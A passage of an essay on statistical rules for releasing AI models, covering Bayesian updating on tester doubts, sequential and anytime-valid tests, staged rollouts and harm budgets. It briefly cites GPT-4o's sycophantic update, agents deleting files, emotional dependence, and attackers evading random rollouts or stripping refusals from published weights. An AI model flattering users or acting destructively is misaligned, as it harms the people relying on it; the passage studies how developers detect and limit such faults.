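3. The expert has doubts. The likelihood ratio is 0.5/0.1, or 5, so the odds rise to about 0.49 and the chance of a fault is 33%.

If the expert had spoken first, the chance would have gone from 10% to 36% and then down to 33%.

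The decision to release the model also depends on how bad each mistake would be. Suppose releasing a faulty model is five times as bad as delaying a sound one. If the chance of a fault is *p*, the expected loss is 5*p* from releasing and 1 − *p* from delaying. Releasing is better when *p* is below 1/6, or about 17%. The company should therefore release the model after the good A/B result, but delay it once the expert raises doubts.

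One person's doubt matters more than the A/B test, even if the test involved a million users, because faulty models pass it nearly as often as sound ones.

The decision depends on the inputs, as the table shows. Each row changes one number and leaves the rest as they were.

| What changes | Chance of a fault | Release if below | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 33% | 17% | Delay |
| Only 2% of new models are faulty | 8% | 17% | Release |
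| The expert doubts 30% of sound models | 14% | 17% | Release |
| Only 10% of faulty models do well in the A/B test | 6% | 17% | Release |
| A faulty release is no worse than a needless delay | 33% | 50% | Release |
| A faulty release is 50 times as bad | 33% | 2% | Delay |

The company doesn't need to know any of these numbers exactly. With the other inputs unchanged, the expert's doubt reverses the decision if the expert is a little more than twice as likely to doubt a faulty model as a sound one. An expert who complains about nearly everything would not meet that standard, but one who rarely complains probably would.

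A sycophantic update such as GPT-4o's may even be more likely than a sound model to get a good A/B result. If so, the likelihood ratio is above 1, and a good result is slight evidence of sycophancy.

### What an early warning is good for

The developer can still act on an early report, an advantage the formula leaves out. Early reports should therefore have extra influence on what to test next, but no extra weight as evidence.

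In the example, the chance of a fault is 33% and the company has received a vague complaint. It could run the A/B test for longer, but it would need eight more good results to bring the chance below 17%, even if those results were independent. They would not be, because the same measure would miss the same fault each time.

The company could instead spend a few days building a test for the problem the expert seems to have noticed. Suppose the test detects the fault in 90% of faulty models and raises a false alarm for 5% of sound ones. If the model passes, the chance of a fault falls from 33% to about 5%. If it fails, the chance rises to about 90%. Either result is enough for the company to decide whether to release the model. If the expert had spoken only on the day before launch, the company would have had no time for the test.

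The new test also protects the company against errors in its initial estimates, because a fairly wide range of estimates would lead to the same decision after the test.

### Five testers with the same doubt

Suppose five experts have doubts, each with a likelihood ratio of 5. If they reached their views independently, the company multiplies the ratios to get 3,125, which raises the probability of a fault from 10% to 99.7%.

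If one expert had the doubt and the other four repeated it after reading the message in a shared channel, the combined ratio for all five is still 5, and the chance of a fault is 36%. A complaint with five names on it may therefore look the same whether a fault is nearly certain or has about a one in three chance.

Most groups of testers fall in between. The right ratio for the second tester is how many times more likely they are to express doubt if the model is faulty than if it is sound, given that they have already heard the first tester's doubt. Suppose someone who has heard a colleague's doubt will agree with it 90% of the time if the model is faulty and 75% of the time if it is sound. Each of the four later doubts then has a ratio of only 1.2, and all five together have a ratio of about 10, which makes the chance of a fault 54%. It would take many more such testers to provide as much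 evidence as five who hadn't spoken to each other.

Testers who notice nothing wrong also provide evidence. In the example, an expert has no doubts about 90% of sound models and 50% of faulty ones, so a report of no doubts has a ratio of 0.56. If five independent experts try the model and only one has doubts, the combined ratio is 0.48. The chance of a fault is then 5%, lower than before anyone tried the model. This assumes that the five are equally good at noticing faults. If the one who objected is the only specialist in the relevant subject, the other four reports are much weaker evidence.

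A company that hears only the complaints can easily give them too much weight. If 50 people try a sound model and each has a 10% chance of disliking it, there is a 99.5% chance that at least one of them will. A report that someone on the staff felt uneasy is then almost no evidence of a problem, unless the company also knows how many people tried the model and said nothing.

### Looking at the results more than once

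Developers usually watch an A/B test while it is running, but ordinary significance tests assume that they look at the results only once, at the end. A result is significant at the 5% level if chance alone would produce a difference at least that large no more than 5% of the time. Someone who checks repeatedly and stops at the first significant result has a higher than 5% chance of finding a significant difference when there is no real one.

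*Size of cancer clinical trials and stopping rules* (Pocock, 1978) tabulates how quickly the chance of a false positive grows when researchers repeatedly test at the 5% level, at evenly spaced times, in a trial of two equally good treatments.

| Number of looks | Chance of at least one false "significant" result |
|---|---|
| 1 | 5% |
| 2 | 8% |
| 5 | 14% |
| 10 | 19% |
| 100 | 37% |
| 1,000 | 53% |

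If a developer keeps checking results as data comes in, with no limit on the number of checks, it will eventually see a false result. Each check includes the data from earlier ones, so the chance of a false result grows more slowly than it would with separate experiments. Even so, a developer that checks daily for ten days, using a 5% significance threshold each time, has about a one in five chance of seeing a difference that isn't there.

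*Game-Theoretic Statistics and Safe Anytime-Valid Inference* (Ramdas, Grünwald and colleagues, 2022) cites an anonymous survey of more than 2,000 psychologists, 56% of whom admitted checking whether their results were significant before deciding whether to collect more data. People who do this rarely think of it as cheating. One researcher who later disavowed her study said that at the time it had "seemed like saving money".

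Pocock's remedy was to fix the number of looks in advance and use a stricter significance level at each one. For five looks, a level of 1.58% each time keeps the overall risk of a false positive at 5%. His example was a trial of two drug combinations for advanced lymphoma. After 25 patients, tumours had responded in 21% of one group and 45% of the other. After 76 patients the rates were almost equal, at 45% and 47%. After 126 they were 34% and 53%, a difference that would have been significant in a single test at the 5% level but was not at the stricter level. Pocock called the result "interesting but inconclusive".

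### Stricter standards for early results

Pocock's rule applies the same standard each time the data are checked. Peter O'Brien and Thomas Fleming later proposed a rule that is very strict at first and relaxes as data accumulate. *Comparison of Bayesian and frequentist group-sequential clinical trial designs* explains that Pocock's rule stops a trial when the difference, measured against the chance variation expected at that point, exceeds a fixed limit. O'Brien and Fleming's rule applies the fixed limit to the accumulated total instead. Early on, that total is based on few patients, so only a very large difference can exceed the limit.

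*Comparison of two strategies for initiating renal replacement therapy*, the protocol for a trial of kidney treatment in intensive care, describes planned analyses after 90, 180 and 270 deaths. O'Brien and Fleming's rule set the significance levels at 0.15%, 1.81% and 4.37%, while Pocock's rule would have set 2.21% each time. Because O'Brien and Fleming's final level is close to the ordinary 5%, the early analyses added little to the size of the trial, which needed 560 patients instead of 546.

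The same approach works for software. In simulated A/B tests from *Approaches to analyzing binary data for large-scale A/B testing*, checking the results four times at an unadjusted 5% level raised the false-positive rate above 11%. O'Brien and Fleming's limits kept it near 5%. With one interim check, the largest sample a test might need rose from 500 to at most 519.

A developer should use a strict early limit for declaring a new model better and a looser one for withdrawing it, and the same A/B test can have both. The strict limit keeps a company from widening access just because the first two days of ratings looked excellent. Early results are the most likely to exaggerate a benefit, as they did in the trials that stopped early for benefit. If a limit of 0.15% also applied to withdrawal, users would stay on a harmful model until the evidence against it was overwhelming, to avoid a false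 alarm that might delay the company by only a few days.

### Wald's sequential test

The methods above add corrections to a test designed for one look. Abraham Wald, a statistician working on manufacturing quality control, designed a test for data that arrive one item at a time and published it in *Sequential Tests of Statistical Hypotheses* (1945). His test uses the same likelihood ratios as the worked example.

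Suppose a developer will accept a model that has a certain fault in 1 conversation per 10,000, but not one that has it in 3 per 10,000. It wants at most a 5% risk each of a false alarm and a missed fault. It starts with a likelihood ratio of 1 and updates it after each conversation.

1. If the fault occurs, multiply the ratio by 3, because the fault is three times as probable at the higher rate.
2. If the conversation is clean, multiply by 0.9997/0.9999, or about 0.9998, because a clean conversation is very slightly less probable at the higher rate.
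3. If the ratio reaches 19, stop the release. If it falls to 1/19, pass the model. Otherwise, continue.

The limit of 19 comes from the error rates, since it is 95% divided by 5%. Each fault multiplies the ratio by 3, so one or two faults can't bring it to the limit. Three faults multiply it by 27, which is enough if they occur within about the first 1,700 conversations, before the clean ones have lowered the ratio too far. If no faults occur, the model passes after about 14,700 conversations, and each fault adds about 5,500 more.

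| Faults so far | Stop the release if they occur within | Pass the model after |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | | 14,700 conversations |
| 1 | | 20,200 |
| 2 | | 25,700 |
| 3 | 1,700 | 31,200 |
| 4 | 7,200 | 36,700 |
| 5 | 12,700 | 42,200 |

The developer can check the results after every conversation because the test already accounts for repeated checks. A conventional test with the same error rates would require the developer to wait for about 52,000 conversations. Wald's test takes about 30,000 on average if the true rate is 1 in 10,000 and somewhat more than 20,000 if it is 3 in 10,000. Wald and Jacob Wolfowitz later proved that no other test with the same error rates needs fewer on average.

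Suppose 10 models in 100 have the higher fault rate and the other 90 have the lower one. The test stops about 9.5 of the faulty models and 4.5 of the sound ones, so a stopped model has roughly a one-in-three chance of being sound, not a 5% chance. As in the worked example, the developer needs the starting odds to judge how likely a stopped model is to be faulty.

The two error rates can also differ. A developer about to publish a model's weights might accept a 20% risk of a false alarm to keep the risk of a missed fault at 1%. Two faults in the first 3,000 conversations would then stop the release, and a model without any faults would need about 21,900 conversations to pass.

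The test works only if somebody defines the fault and recognises it in each conversation, so it would not have caught GPT-4o's sycophancy while nobody was measuring it. It also assumes that the conversations are independent and resemble those the public will have, which is often untrue of early samples.

### Tests that allow any number of looks

Wald's test needs two specific fault rates, but a developer may know only that the new model should be no worse than the old one. It may also not want to commit to when it will stop checking the results. Newer methods called anytime-valid tests keep the risk of a false alarm below a set limit, however often anyone checks and whatever their reason for stopping.

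Ramdas and colleagues explain the idea as a bet. A gambler starts with $1 and bets, conversation by conversation, that the new model is worse than the old one. The odds are fair if the two models are equally good, so the gambler can't expect to make money unless they differ. If the gambler's money grows to $20, either the gambler has been very lucky or the new model is worse. The chance of ever reaching $20 in a fair game is at most 1 in 20, no matter how long it goes on, so a developer who raises the alarm at $20 has at most a 5% risk of a false alarm.

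When the test compares two specific fault rates, the gambler's best strategy is to bet so that the money tracks the likelihood ratio, which makes the bet closely related to Wald's test. Both are also connected to Bayes' rule. *Anytime-Valid Inference for Multinomial Count Data* (Lindon and Malek, 2020) starts from even odds, updates them on the evidence, and uses the result as the gambler's money. If the company stops as soon as the odds against equality reach 20 to 1, its false-alarm rate stays at or below 5%.

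Lindon, at Netflix, and Malek, at DeepMind, were thinking of software releases. A canary test is an A/B test that counts errors. The longer it takes to detect a fault, the more users it affects.

One method looks only at which version each error comes from. Suppose half the users in the test have the new version and half have the old one. If the two are equally reliable, the next error is equally likely to come from either group, so the developer can ignore successful conversations and changes in traffic. If the first seven errors all come from the new version, the odds that the two versions differ in reliability are 16 to 1 under the formula's simplest setting. An eighth raises the odds to about 28 to 1, which is enough to stop the release.

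Bets also help with testers who have conferred. *Game-Theoretic Statistics and Safe Anytime-Valid Inference* calls the gambler's winnings an e-value. According to *E-values as statistical evidence* (2026), a developer can multiply e-values that arrive in sequence if each is valid given everything that came before it. The second of the five testers failed this condition. A developer that doesn't know how much its testers influenced each other can average the e-values instead. *Recipes for Calibration Checks in Safety-Critical Applications* (2026) points out that the average is valid however dependent the e-values are. Five doubts that each have a ratio of 5 average to 5, the same as one doubt, and so would five hundred. This is very cautious, but people repeating each other can't inflate the result.

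Researchers have begun to apply these tests to language models. *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (2026) describes a system called E-valuator, which scores an AI's work after each step and compares how probable the scores would be for a successful task and for a failed one. It raises an alarm when the ratio of these probabilities passes a limit. Because the probabilities are estimated from past examples, the system's guarantee is slightly weaker than the exact one. The same problem affects any company that estimates its likelihood ratios from its own records.

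Anytime-valid tests often need more data to detect the same fault than a test that checks the results only once, at a set time. That is a reasonable trade-off for a developer who will check the results every day anyway.

### Do repeated looks matter if the developer uses Bayes' rule?

Statisticians have argued about this for decades. Anscombe's *Sequential Medical Trials* (1963), a review of a book by Peter Armitage, argued that data should be interpreted using the likelihoods of what was actually observed, not error rates. On this view, it doesn't matter whether the company looked at the conversations once or a hundred times, because the conversations are the same.

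This is right about the company's belief if its prior, the estimate before any evidence, expresses what the company really believed. Ramdas and colleagues agree that planned peeking does not affect Bayesian conclusions under that condition. Problems arise when people use a convenient default prior, especially one that depends on a feature of the data, such as the sample size. *Claims, Designs, and Guarantees* (2026), a review of recent statistical practice, likewise calls the claim that Bayesian tests are immune to stopping rules "folklore" that holds only under specific conditions.

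Release decisions seldom fully meet the condition, because the person who sets the prior usually wants to launch. Error rates are more practical here because outsiders can check them without knowing what anyone believed. If a company says its test stops at most 5% of sound models, someone can simulate the test to check this. A developer can use Bayes' rule to decide about a single model and error rates to check that its procedure works over many models. Likelihood ratios with a fixed limit of 20 serve both purposes.

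### Rules written before the results

All of these methods require the developer to choose limits before seeing the data. After seeing the results, a developer can easily find a reason to dismiss a bad number or switch to a measure that looks better. Pocock advised researchers to choose one main measure in advance and use the others as informal checks.

Several groups have proposed written release rules for products built on language models. In *Automated Self-Testing as a Quality Gate* (2026), an automatic check releases a new version if it meets every threshold, rejects it if any measure falls far short, and sends narrow failures to the engineers. *How to Dogfood Your AI Chat Agent* (2026) uses three sets of tests, and a very bad result in any one blocks the release, even if the other scores are good. In practice, only one of the three sets works automatically, and the other two inform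 people's decisions.

Requiring every measure to pass causes false alarms for the same reason that repeated looks do. If a sound model has a 5% chance of failing each of five independent measures, it has a 23% chance of failing at least one. That may be acceptable if a failure leads to further investigation, but it is a problem if a failure cancels the release.

*AGO AI Quality Gate* (2026), written for systems that look up documents before answering, uses Bayes' rule to estimate how often a system gives acceptable answers. If a system passes 20 tests out of 20, the default settings give a 95% range for the true pass rate of about 84% to almost 100%. When the evidence for the old and new versions is too close to tell them apart, a person decides. The method records its thresholds separately from the evidence, so a company that becomes more willing to take risks has to change a recorded number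 rather than quietly reinterpret the results.

These proposals are for small products, and none includes evidence that its rule leads to better releases. They also cover only faults that somebody thought to measure. A sensible rulebook therefore needs a provision for surprises. For example, a specific objection from an experienced tester could hold the release until someone has answered it in writing or tested it, without giving the tester a veto.

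Frontier developers are less precise in public. OpenAI said in *Managing frontier AI risk* that it now requires "stronger evidence of aligned behavior throughout training", but did not say how strong that evidence must be.

### Different standards for pausing and resuming

Pausing a release should take less evidence than resuming it. If continuing with a faulty model is 100 times as bad as a needless pause of a few hours, the developer should pause whenever the chance of a fault is above about 1%.

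OpenAI adopted a rule of this kind for its internal models in August 2026. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026), staff have 30 minutes to investigate an alert about a likely breach of a critical security boundary. If they can't establish in that time that it is a false alarm, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity, even without proof that anything is wrong.

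A developer needs a separate standard for resuming a release, because with one limit for both delaying and resuming, it could restart on confidence in its own repairs alone. In the worked example, the company delayed the model when the chance of a fault was 33%. If its engineers make a fix and believe that such fixes work four times out of five, the estimated chance drops to about 7%, well below the limit for release, though nobody has tested the fix. The company should require new evidence before resuming, preferably from a test that the engineers who made the fix did not design.

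OpenAI also applied a stricter standard to restarting. While its largest planned training run was on hold, it carried out smaller runs and evaluations to gather more evidence of alignment.

### Who should see the results first?

In a medical trial, an independent data monitoring committee of doctors and statisticians with no stake in the outcome usually examines the early results in confidence and advises whether to stop. The protocol for a Dutch trial of antipsychotic drugs, *To continue or not to continue?*, assigns this task to an independent statistician, who checks the results after one year and after three. At the first check, only a difference significant at the 0.21% level can stop the trial.

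Keeping early results secret is important because they change people's behaviour. Pocock warned that doctors who see an interesting but uncertain difference may treat their patients differently, which spoils the rest of the trial. A release team faces a similar problem if everyone knows that users love the new model before experts finish testing it.

Medicine was slow to adopt these habits. Of the 38 cancer researchers who answered Pocock's question about stopping rules, 22 had none. American and European regulators endorsed planned interim analyses in 1998, more than two decades after McPherson warned about repeated looks at the data (Gluud and Thorlund, 2025, *Long overdue recognition of Klim McPherson's 1974 article on sequential analysis*). Monitoring committees are now much more common, but many trials still use them loosely.

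An AI company could set up a similar committee for large releases. Its members, but not the product managers, would see the A/B results during the test. The committee would apply limits written in advance, and the company would publish any decision to overrule it. The assessors now working inside OpenAI don't fill this role because they can't block a launch, and OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group doesn't because it consists of company leaders.

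The comparison with medicine has limits, because a trial committee watches a few outcomes over years, while a release team may have a week to look for hundreds of possible failures. Engineers also need to see fault reports immediately to fix the problems. The company could pass on those reports at once and keep approval ratings and return visits confidential until the end of a stage. This would take very little effort, and it would keep the most flattering numbers from influencing the expert testers.

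### The problem of invented numbers

A critic could object that the worked example relies on guesses, such as the assumption that experts doubt half of faulty models. The resulting 33% may end up on a slide, where it looks like a measurement. A manager who wants to launch could get the answer they want by raising the expert's assumed false-alarm rate from 10% to 30%.

The danger is real, but leaving out the numbers doesn't remove the guesses. A company that launches despite an expert's doubt has already judged that the doubt is weak evidence, that faults are rare, or that a faulty release would do little damage. If it writes the numbers down, colleagues can see which of these it believed and dispute that one. In the example, they would only need to discuss whether doubts are at least about twice as common with faulty models, which is much easier than arguing about whether something "feels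 off".

The company could make manipulation harder by having someone who isn't responsible for the launch write the estimates before the results arrive. It could also report a range of plausible values. The exact numbers matter only if the decision changes within that range, in which case the company needs another test.

Real records would slowly replace some of the guesses. Suppose four of a company's last 20 updates turned out to be faulty, and its testers had objected to two of those four and to two of the 16 sound ones. This suggests a likelihood ratio of 4. Under the method from *AGO AI Quality Gate*, however, the testers' true rate of objection could be anywhere from about 15% to 85% for faulty models, and from 4% to 36% for sound ones, so the testers could be excellent judges or useless ones. A company that releases many small updates will learn faster than one that releases two large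 models a year.

The objection is strongest for new kinds of fault, because there is no record from which to estimate a likelihood. In wartime notes that Ramdas and colleagues quote, Alan Turing advised that when it is too hard to estimate a probability from all the evidence, it may be better to use only part of it. A developer can do this by calculating from the evidence it has counts for, such as errors in an A/B test, and describing the rest in words beside the result. Pocock took a similar view of cancer trials. He expected the final decision to be subjective, because researchers would also consider their experience and evidence from elsewhere, but he wanted the statistics to be a primary factor.

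## How fast should access widen as evidence comes in?

A developer that decides to continue a release must also decide how many more people get the new model, and how soon. Going from 1% of users to everyone in one step loses most of the protection of the small stage. Adding one percentage point a week would delay the full release of a sound model by nearly two years. Software companies face this choice with every app update, and some use an algorithm to decide.

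### How software companies automate a rollout

*Safely and Quickly Deploying New Features with a Staged Rollout Framework* (Zhao, Liu and Deb, 2019) describes a system at Uber that releases new features with little human attention. In the paper's example, 1% of users get the feature on the first day, 5% on the second, then 20%, 50% and 100%. At every stage before the last, an equal number of users keep the old version for comparison. A sequential test repeatedly checks measures such as crashes, logins and orders, and controls its false-alarm rate however often it runs. If a measure gets significantly worse, the system alerts the engineers, and they or the system can switch the feature off.

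Each rollout contains a single feature, so the engineers know what caused a fault. OpenAI's testers could not know this with the GPT-4o update because it combined several changes.

Uber's engineers also had to correct for people who use the app many times. A test that treats every session as independent raises too many false alarms, so they split the users into ten random groups and measured how much the result changed when they left out each group in turn. An AI company has the same problem when 200 employees produce 40,000 conversations.

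If the test raises no alarm, the feature may be sound, or too few people may have it for the test to detect the fault. Uber therefore needed a separate rule for the pace, and Zhao and colleagues compared three:

- **Time.** The engineers fix the percentages and dates in advance, and the feature moves to the next stage unless the test raises an alarm.
- **Statistical power**, which is the chance that a test detects a fault of a given size. The engineers might want an 80% chance of detecting a 2% change within a week, and the system works out how many users that takes.
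- **Risk.** The engineers name a loss they want to avoid, such as losing trips from more than 1,000 users, and the chance of it they will accept. The system then picks the largest next stage that stays within that chance.

Each rule ran 200 times on data from a real rollout of a sound feature and 200 times on the same data with an artificial fault that averaged 5%. The risk rule was set to allow a 10% chance of exceeding the limit on losses.

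| Rule | Hours to detect the fault | Hours to release a sound feature fully | Faulty rollouts that exceeded the loss limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time, slower (1%, 5%, 20%, 50%) | 58 | 67 | 12% |
| Time, faster (1%, 10%, 20%, 50%) | 52 | 63 | 22% |
| Power | 54 | 60 | 14% |
| Risk | 44 | 52 | 12% |

The risk rule was the fastest in both respects, but on artificial data it exceeded the limit in 10% of runs, compared with 5% for the slower timetable. It gains speed by using up the risk that the engineers said they would accept. Zhao and colleagues still recommend starting with a timetable, because it is easy to understand and safe enough for most business purposes.

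Netflix runs canary tests when it updates its apps, and its developers often repeated tests designed to be run only once. Lindon, Sanden and Shirikian (2022), in *Rapid Regression Detection in Software Deployments through Sequential Testing*, replaced these with a sequential test. In one release, films took longer to start playing, and the new test flagged the fault in about 65 seconds. In another, a bug stopped some devices from playing anything, and the test flagged it in about 11 seconds. The older tests would have taken 30 minutes or more. Netflix chose which two cases to publish, so they show what the test can do but are weaker evidence of its usual performance.

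The Netflix test compares the whole range of results, while Uber's compares averages. An update could start films slightly faster for most people but much more slowly for people with poor connections, who were already the most likely to cancel, and the average would hardly change. Harm to a few chatbot users can go unnoticed in an average satisfaction score in the same way.

Detecting a fault also takes much less data than measuring it. In the case of the slow films, the test took about a minute to establish that the new version was worse, but by then Netflix knew only that the typical delay had risen by between 11 and 255 milliseconds. Knowing that a version is worse is enough to stop a rollout, but a developer that wants to continue despite some harm needs to know how much harm there is.

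### Setting a harm budget

A harm budget is the total harm a developer decides in advance to tolerate during a rollout. *Balancing Risk and Reward* (Li, Mao and Bojinov, 2023) develops this idea into a method for choosing the size of each stage.

1. The developer sets a budget *B* and a tolerated chance *δ* of exceeding it over the whole rollout.
2. It divides *δ* between the stages. If there are five stages and *δ* is 5%, each stage can have a 1.02% chance of going over the budget, because 0.9898 multiplied by itself five times is 0.95.
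3. After each stage, it estimates the harm so far by comparing users of the new version with a random group who kept the old one. This is always an estimate, because nobody can observe how the same person would have fared with the other version.
4. It calculates, for any possible size of the next stage, the chance that the total harm would then exceed *B*.
5. It chooses the largest size for which that chance is at most 1.02%. If no size qualifies, nobody gets the new version at the next stage.

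The method never gives the new version to more than half the users, because an even split makes the comparison most precise. The developer decides separately whether to expand access from half the users to everyone.

Uber's risk rule applies its full tolerance at each stage, whereas Li and colleagues divide a single tolerance across the whole rollout. In 5,000 simulated rollouts with a 5% tolerance, harm exceeded the budget about 1.2% of the time, so their method was slightly more cautious than necessary. The result was similar for yes-or-no outcomes and for outcomes with occasional extreme values.

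A developer can also hold back part of the budget for later stages. In a simulation of an update that was harmful at first and improved over time, this helped the update reach half the users sooner, because some budget remained when it started to work well.

Any timetable for widening access implies that some amount of harm is acceptable, even though planning for harm can look callous. Li and colleagues showed this with a six-stage release at LinkedIn, whose data scientists had chosen the stages without setting a budget for harm. LinkedIn could not share individual users' data, so the researchers simulated individual data from group figures. LinkedIn's schedule roughly matched the one their method would have produced for a particular budget. An outsider with similar figures could estimate how much harm a company had been willing to risk.

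*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) asks how developers could apply their standards for acceptable risk more consistently, so outsiders can compare them. A published harm budget would help, because outsiders cannot compare OpenAI's promise to "sufficiently minimize" severe harm with other developers' standards.

Deciding how to measure total harm is difficult. The basic method sums harm over all users, so a thousand small annoyances could count for as much as one disaster. Li and colleagues let the developer define harm differently, for example as the worst change among several measures, but this needs more computation and generally widens access more slowly.

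### How two complaints can halve the next stage

The following example is invented. For simplicity, it counts every complaint, while the full method would subtract those the old version would have received anyway.

Suppose a company accepts a 5% chance of receiving more than 50 serious complaints during a five-stage rollout, so it allows each stage a chance of about 1%. The first stage has 10,000 users. The company starts from the Jeffreys prior, a standard assumption when little is known about the complaint rate beforehand.

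If nobody complains, the company can be 99% sure that the complaint rate is below about 3.3 per 10,000 users. At that rate, about 150,000 users would produce the maximum of 50 complaints, so the next stage can have at most that many users. If two people complain, the upper bound on the rate rises to about 7.5 per 10,000 and only 48 more complaints are allowed, so the next stage can have about 64,000 users.

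Chance variation in the next stage lowers both figures, because a rate that produces 50 complaints on average will sometimes produce 60. The table's last column accounts for this.

| Complaints among the first 10,000 users | Largest next stage, from the 99% limit on the rate | Allowing for chance variation too |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 150,000 | 148,000 |
| 1 | 86,000 | 84,000 |
| 2 | 64,000 | 61,000 |
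| 5 | 36,000 | 34,000 |
| 10 | 21,000 | 19,000 |
| 20 | 9,000 | 8,000 |

Just two complaints among 10,000 people cut the next stage by more than half. The company is right to react this strongly because it has almost no other evidence about the rate. If 20 people had already complained, two more would carry the same weight as evidence but shrink the next stage by only about a seventh.

The number of users allowed also depends on what the company assumed beforehand about the complaint rate. If it treated every possible rate as equally likely, a first stage with no complaints would allow about 109,000 users instead of 150,000. The two assumptions give closer results once some complaints have come in.

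### Which assumptions hold for frontier AI?

This calculation works only if the company can count the harms, sees them soon after they happen, and can absorb each one. The harms must also affect only the users who have the new version, and end when the company withdraws it. Most faults in an app meet these conditions. Some risks from frontier AI do too, but others fall far short of them.

Crashes are easy to notice, but Pan (2026) points out in *Why Gradual Rollouts Don't Work for AI Features* that a language model giving subtly wrong advice produces no error messages and runs at normal speed. An engineer watching the usual measures would see nothing wrong. Agent failures are even harder to detect. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (2026) notes that many of them appear only in the steps leading to the final output, and advises developers to monitor those steps and have experts read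 a sample.

The count also depends on what the developer calls a failure. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) forecasts harm by multiplying a model's failure rate by the expected number of requests, and repeats the forecast under different definitions of failure. A developer with a harm budget has an incentive to undercount, because harms it does not count use up none of the budget, so a company that measures badly can widen access faster than one that measures well. Outsiders should ask how a company counts harms before crediting it for staying within its budget.

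Suppose that, in the example, each harm takes about a month to appear and the first stage lasts one day. Only one harm in thirty will have appeared when the company chooses the next stage, so a day without complaints is compatible with about 100 harms among the first 10,000 users, twice the whole budget. Emotional dependence and encouraged delusions pose this problem because they build up over weeks. A company could make each stage last months, but that would also delay every improvement. Widening access at the normal pace while keeping a small random group on the old version for half a year would cause less delay and would at least measure the harm. Uber's schedule, like most others that end at 100%, leaves nobody on the old version for comparison.

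A budget of 50 harms assumes that the company can survive and learn from them. For help with a biological attack, the acceptable number is zero. If the company allowed a 1% chance of a single catastrophe at each stage, which is far too high, a clean first stage of 10,000 users would allow a next stage of about 200, not 150,000. After a million clean users, it would allow about 20,000. Access would grow by 2% at a time, and the clean stages would still provide almost no evidence about an event that happens once in a hundred million conversations.

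Makers of self-driving cars faced this problem earlier. *CUBICS* (2026) observes that driving enough miles to show safety against rare catastrophes is impractical. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) offers a partial solution for language models. Its method scores each query's risk on a continuous scale rather than waiting for a failure, then uses the growth of that risk to forecast what will happen with many more queries. This requires orders of magnitude fewer queries than the model will receive in use, but the forecast assumes that the test queries resemble the real ones.

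Because counting failures is no help with a catastrophe, developers have to argue from other evidence, as they would in a safety case.

Li and colleagues' method sets the size of each stage based on what happened in earlier ones. It failed in one of their simulations, where the new version did more damage at each successive stage. Attackers could produce that pattern by waiting until access is wide and their requests no longer stand out. In the example, two complaints in the first stage allow 61,000 users in the second. If attackers arrive then and the complaint rate rises tenfold, the company should expect about 122 more complaints, but only 48 remain in its budget.

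Attackers can get around a random rollout by opening many accounts. Someone who opens 100 has a 63% chance of getting at least one into the first 1% of users. One account may be enough for this kind of misuse, so giving the model to 1% of users does not limit the harm to 1%. Vetting customers, as developers did in the restricted releases of 2026, is better at keeping attackers out.

Li and colleagues assume that what happens to one user does not depend on which version other users have. A jailbreak violates this assumption because the first person to find one can post it for everyone. So does an agent that attacks someone else's server, since the victim may not be a customer and so may appear in neither group. Harm that spreads can also make the comparison between groups misleading. If the new version helps people flood a forum with convincing fake reviews, users of the old version read them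 too, so both groups are worse off and the difference between them may be close to zero.

*Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) proposes release rules for agents that modify themselves. Under these rules, a test on a share of the traffic may be enough for an agent that only reads and summarises documents. An agent with powerful tools can do things that a rollback will not undo, so it also needs controls on each transaction and a plan for repairing the damage.

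A developer cannot take back a model's weights after publishing them. Hosting the model for three months first would reveal many ordinary faults, but it would not show what happens when people train away the model's refusals, because nobody could do that until the weights were published.

### Where gradual widening works

Widening access gradually is very good for catching frequent, visible faults and limiting the damage they cause. It is much weaker against deliberate misuse, and it provides almost no evidence that a catastrophe will not happen.

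| Risk | What gradual widening achieves | What the developer also needs |
|---|---|---|
| Crashes, slow replies, worse answers to common questions | Catches most of them early | Little else |
| Needless refusals | Catches them, since the affected users complain | A count of dangerous requests that got through |
| An agent that deletes files or sends unwanted emails | Fewer people suffer, but their loss may be permanent | Backups and limits on what the agent can do |
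| Flattery and emotional dependence | Helps only if the developer measures them directly | A comparison group that lasts for months |
| Fraud and hacking | Limits careless criminals more than determined ones | Attack testing, identity checks, monitoring |
| Help with a mass-casualty attack | Almost nothing | Safeguards that work for the first user |
| Misuse of published weights | Nothing after publication | A decision before publication |

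Even for the last three rows, widening access in steps has some value because it gives a developer time to strengthen its filters between stages. But the developer would be wrong to treat getting through each stage as evidence that the risk is small.

### Rollout methods designed for AI

Many companies that build on language models directly copy the staged rollouts used for other software. *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (2026) recommends giving a changed system to 5–10% of traffic, watching it for 24 to 48 hours, and rolling back if user satisfaction or the share of correctly constrained answers falls. GitLab's *Code Suggestions Model Rollout Guide*, for its code-completion tool, sends a new model to GitLab's own staff first and then to a growing percentage of users. This approach is reasonable for a coding tool, but it would have approved the GPT-4o update, because users were satisfied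 with it.

According to *Retrain, Alert, or Rollback?* (2026), researchers have given little formal attention to canary releases of models when the data is changing. In that case, the period in which a developer compares the old and new versions is unusual, and the new version may have learned from bad data. ChatGPT's users change their behaviour from week to week, so large companies face this problem too.

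It helps to collect evidence before anybody relies on the model. For high-risk uses, *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) suggests a shadow deployment, in which the model runs alongside the existing process and staff record its answers without acting on them. For features that influence people's actions, it recommends a limited rollout with stopping criteria fixed in advance. A shadow deployment uses none of the harm budget, but it cannot show how people would react to the answers.

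A developer could also widen access by the difficulty of requests instead of the number of users. *Your AI Feature Ramp Is Rolling Out on the Wrong Axis* (2026), another post on Pan's site, tianpan.co, argues that the harm an AI feature can do depends on how many difficult inputs it receives, and that a rollout by percentage of users ignores this. The post overstates the point, since a random 1% of users will on average send 1% of the difficult inputs. But if a few customers send most of them, the first stage may include none of those customers or several. A developer could send easy requests to the new model first and keep hard ones on the old model until the easy ones have gone well.

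*Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents* similarly limits a new version's permissions and workload as well as its traffic. This suits frontier agents better than a traffic percentage alone, because an agent that can only read files can do less damage to a million people than an agent with administrator rights can do to a hundred. It also requires that someone have explicit authority to stop the trial, and it forbids the new version from changing itself during the trial, since it would then no longer be the version that passed the earlier tests.

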